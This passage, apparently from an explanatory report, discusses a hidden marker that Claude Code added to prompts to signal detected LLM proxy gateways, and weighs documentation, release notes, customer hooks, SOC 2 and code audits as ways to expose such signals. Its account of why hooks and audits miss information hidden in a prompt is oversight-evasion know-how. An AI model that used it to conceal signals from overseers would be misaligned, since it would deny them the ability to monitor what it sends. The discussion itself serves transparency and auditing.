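A documented telemetry field in place of the marker would have been visible to users, but documentation can't reveal a signal that the company decides to leave out. Anthropic's *Data usage* page was already quite detailed in May, when the marker was active. It described the usage statistics and error reports that Claude Code sent, and how to turn them off. It also said that Claude Code worked with most popular VPNs and "LLM proxies", but didn't mention that the client classified the addresses of those proxies.

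The same page describes a check that reveals more to Anthropic than the marker did. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which compares it with a list of unsafe sites. This happens even for customers who get Claude through Amazon or Google, unless they turn the check off. Anthropic was evidently willing to document this check, though people visiting a website have less reason to evade a check than resellers do.

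Complete release notes would have exposed the marker on 2 April if they had covered security checks. Anthropic's notes do include some important changes in behaviour. Classmethod (2026), summarising the notes for version 2.1.198, reports that background agents now save and upload finished code and open a draft for review, where they used to stop and ask first. But Anthropic decides what goes in the notes, and independent lists don't fully solve that problem. Tech Dev Notes lists new settings and internal controls in each release, but the marker read a setting that already existed.

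Anthropic has continued to add tools for companies that want to supervise Claude. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists expanded hooks and audit tools in version 2.1.335, which Releasebot first recorded on 3 December. Hooks run a customer's own commands at set points, such as before Claude edits a file. They help control what the agent does, but they probably wouldn't have revealed the marker, because the client added it to the prompt without Claude taking any action.

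An outside audit could have exposed the marker if the auditor had access to the readable source code and had to compare everything the client sent with Anthropic's documentation. The usual security certificates are less demanding. BestHub reports that Anthropic says Claude Code complies with SOC 2, a standard under which accountants examine a company's security controls. An auditor can confirm that a company reviews its code changes properly without checking whether a particular apostrophe carries hidden information.

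A code audit is the most promising remedy for a company that wants to keep its detection methods secret. The auditor could read the domain list in confidence and tell the public only that Claude Code checks gateways and reports the result. But the auditor would have to review every release that changes what the client sends, since an audit finished at the end of March would have been out of date by 2 April.
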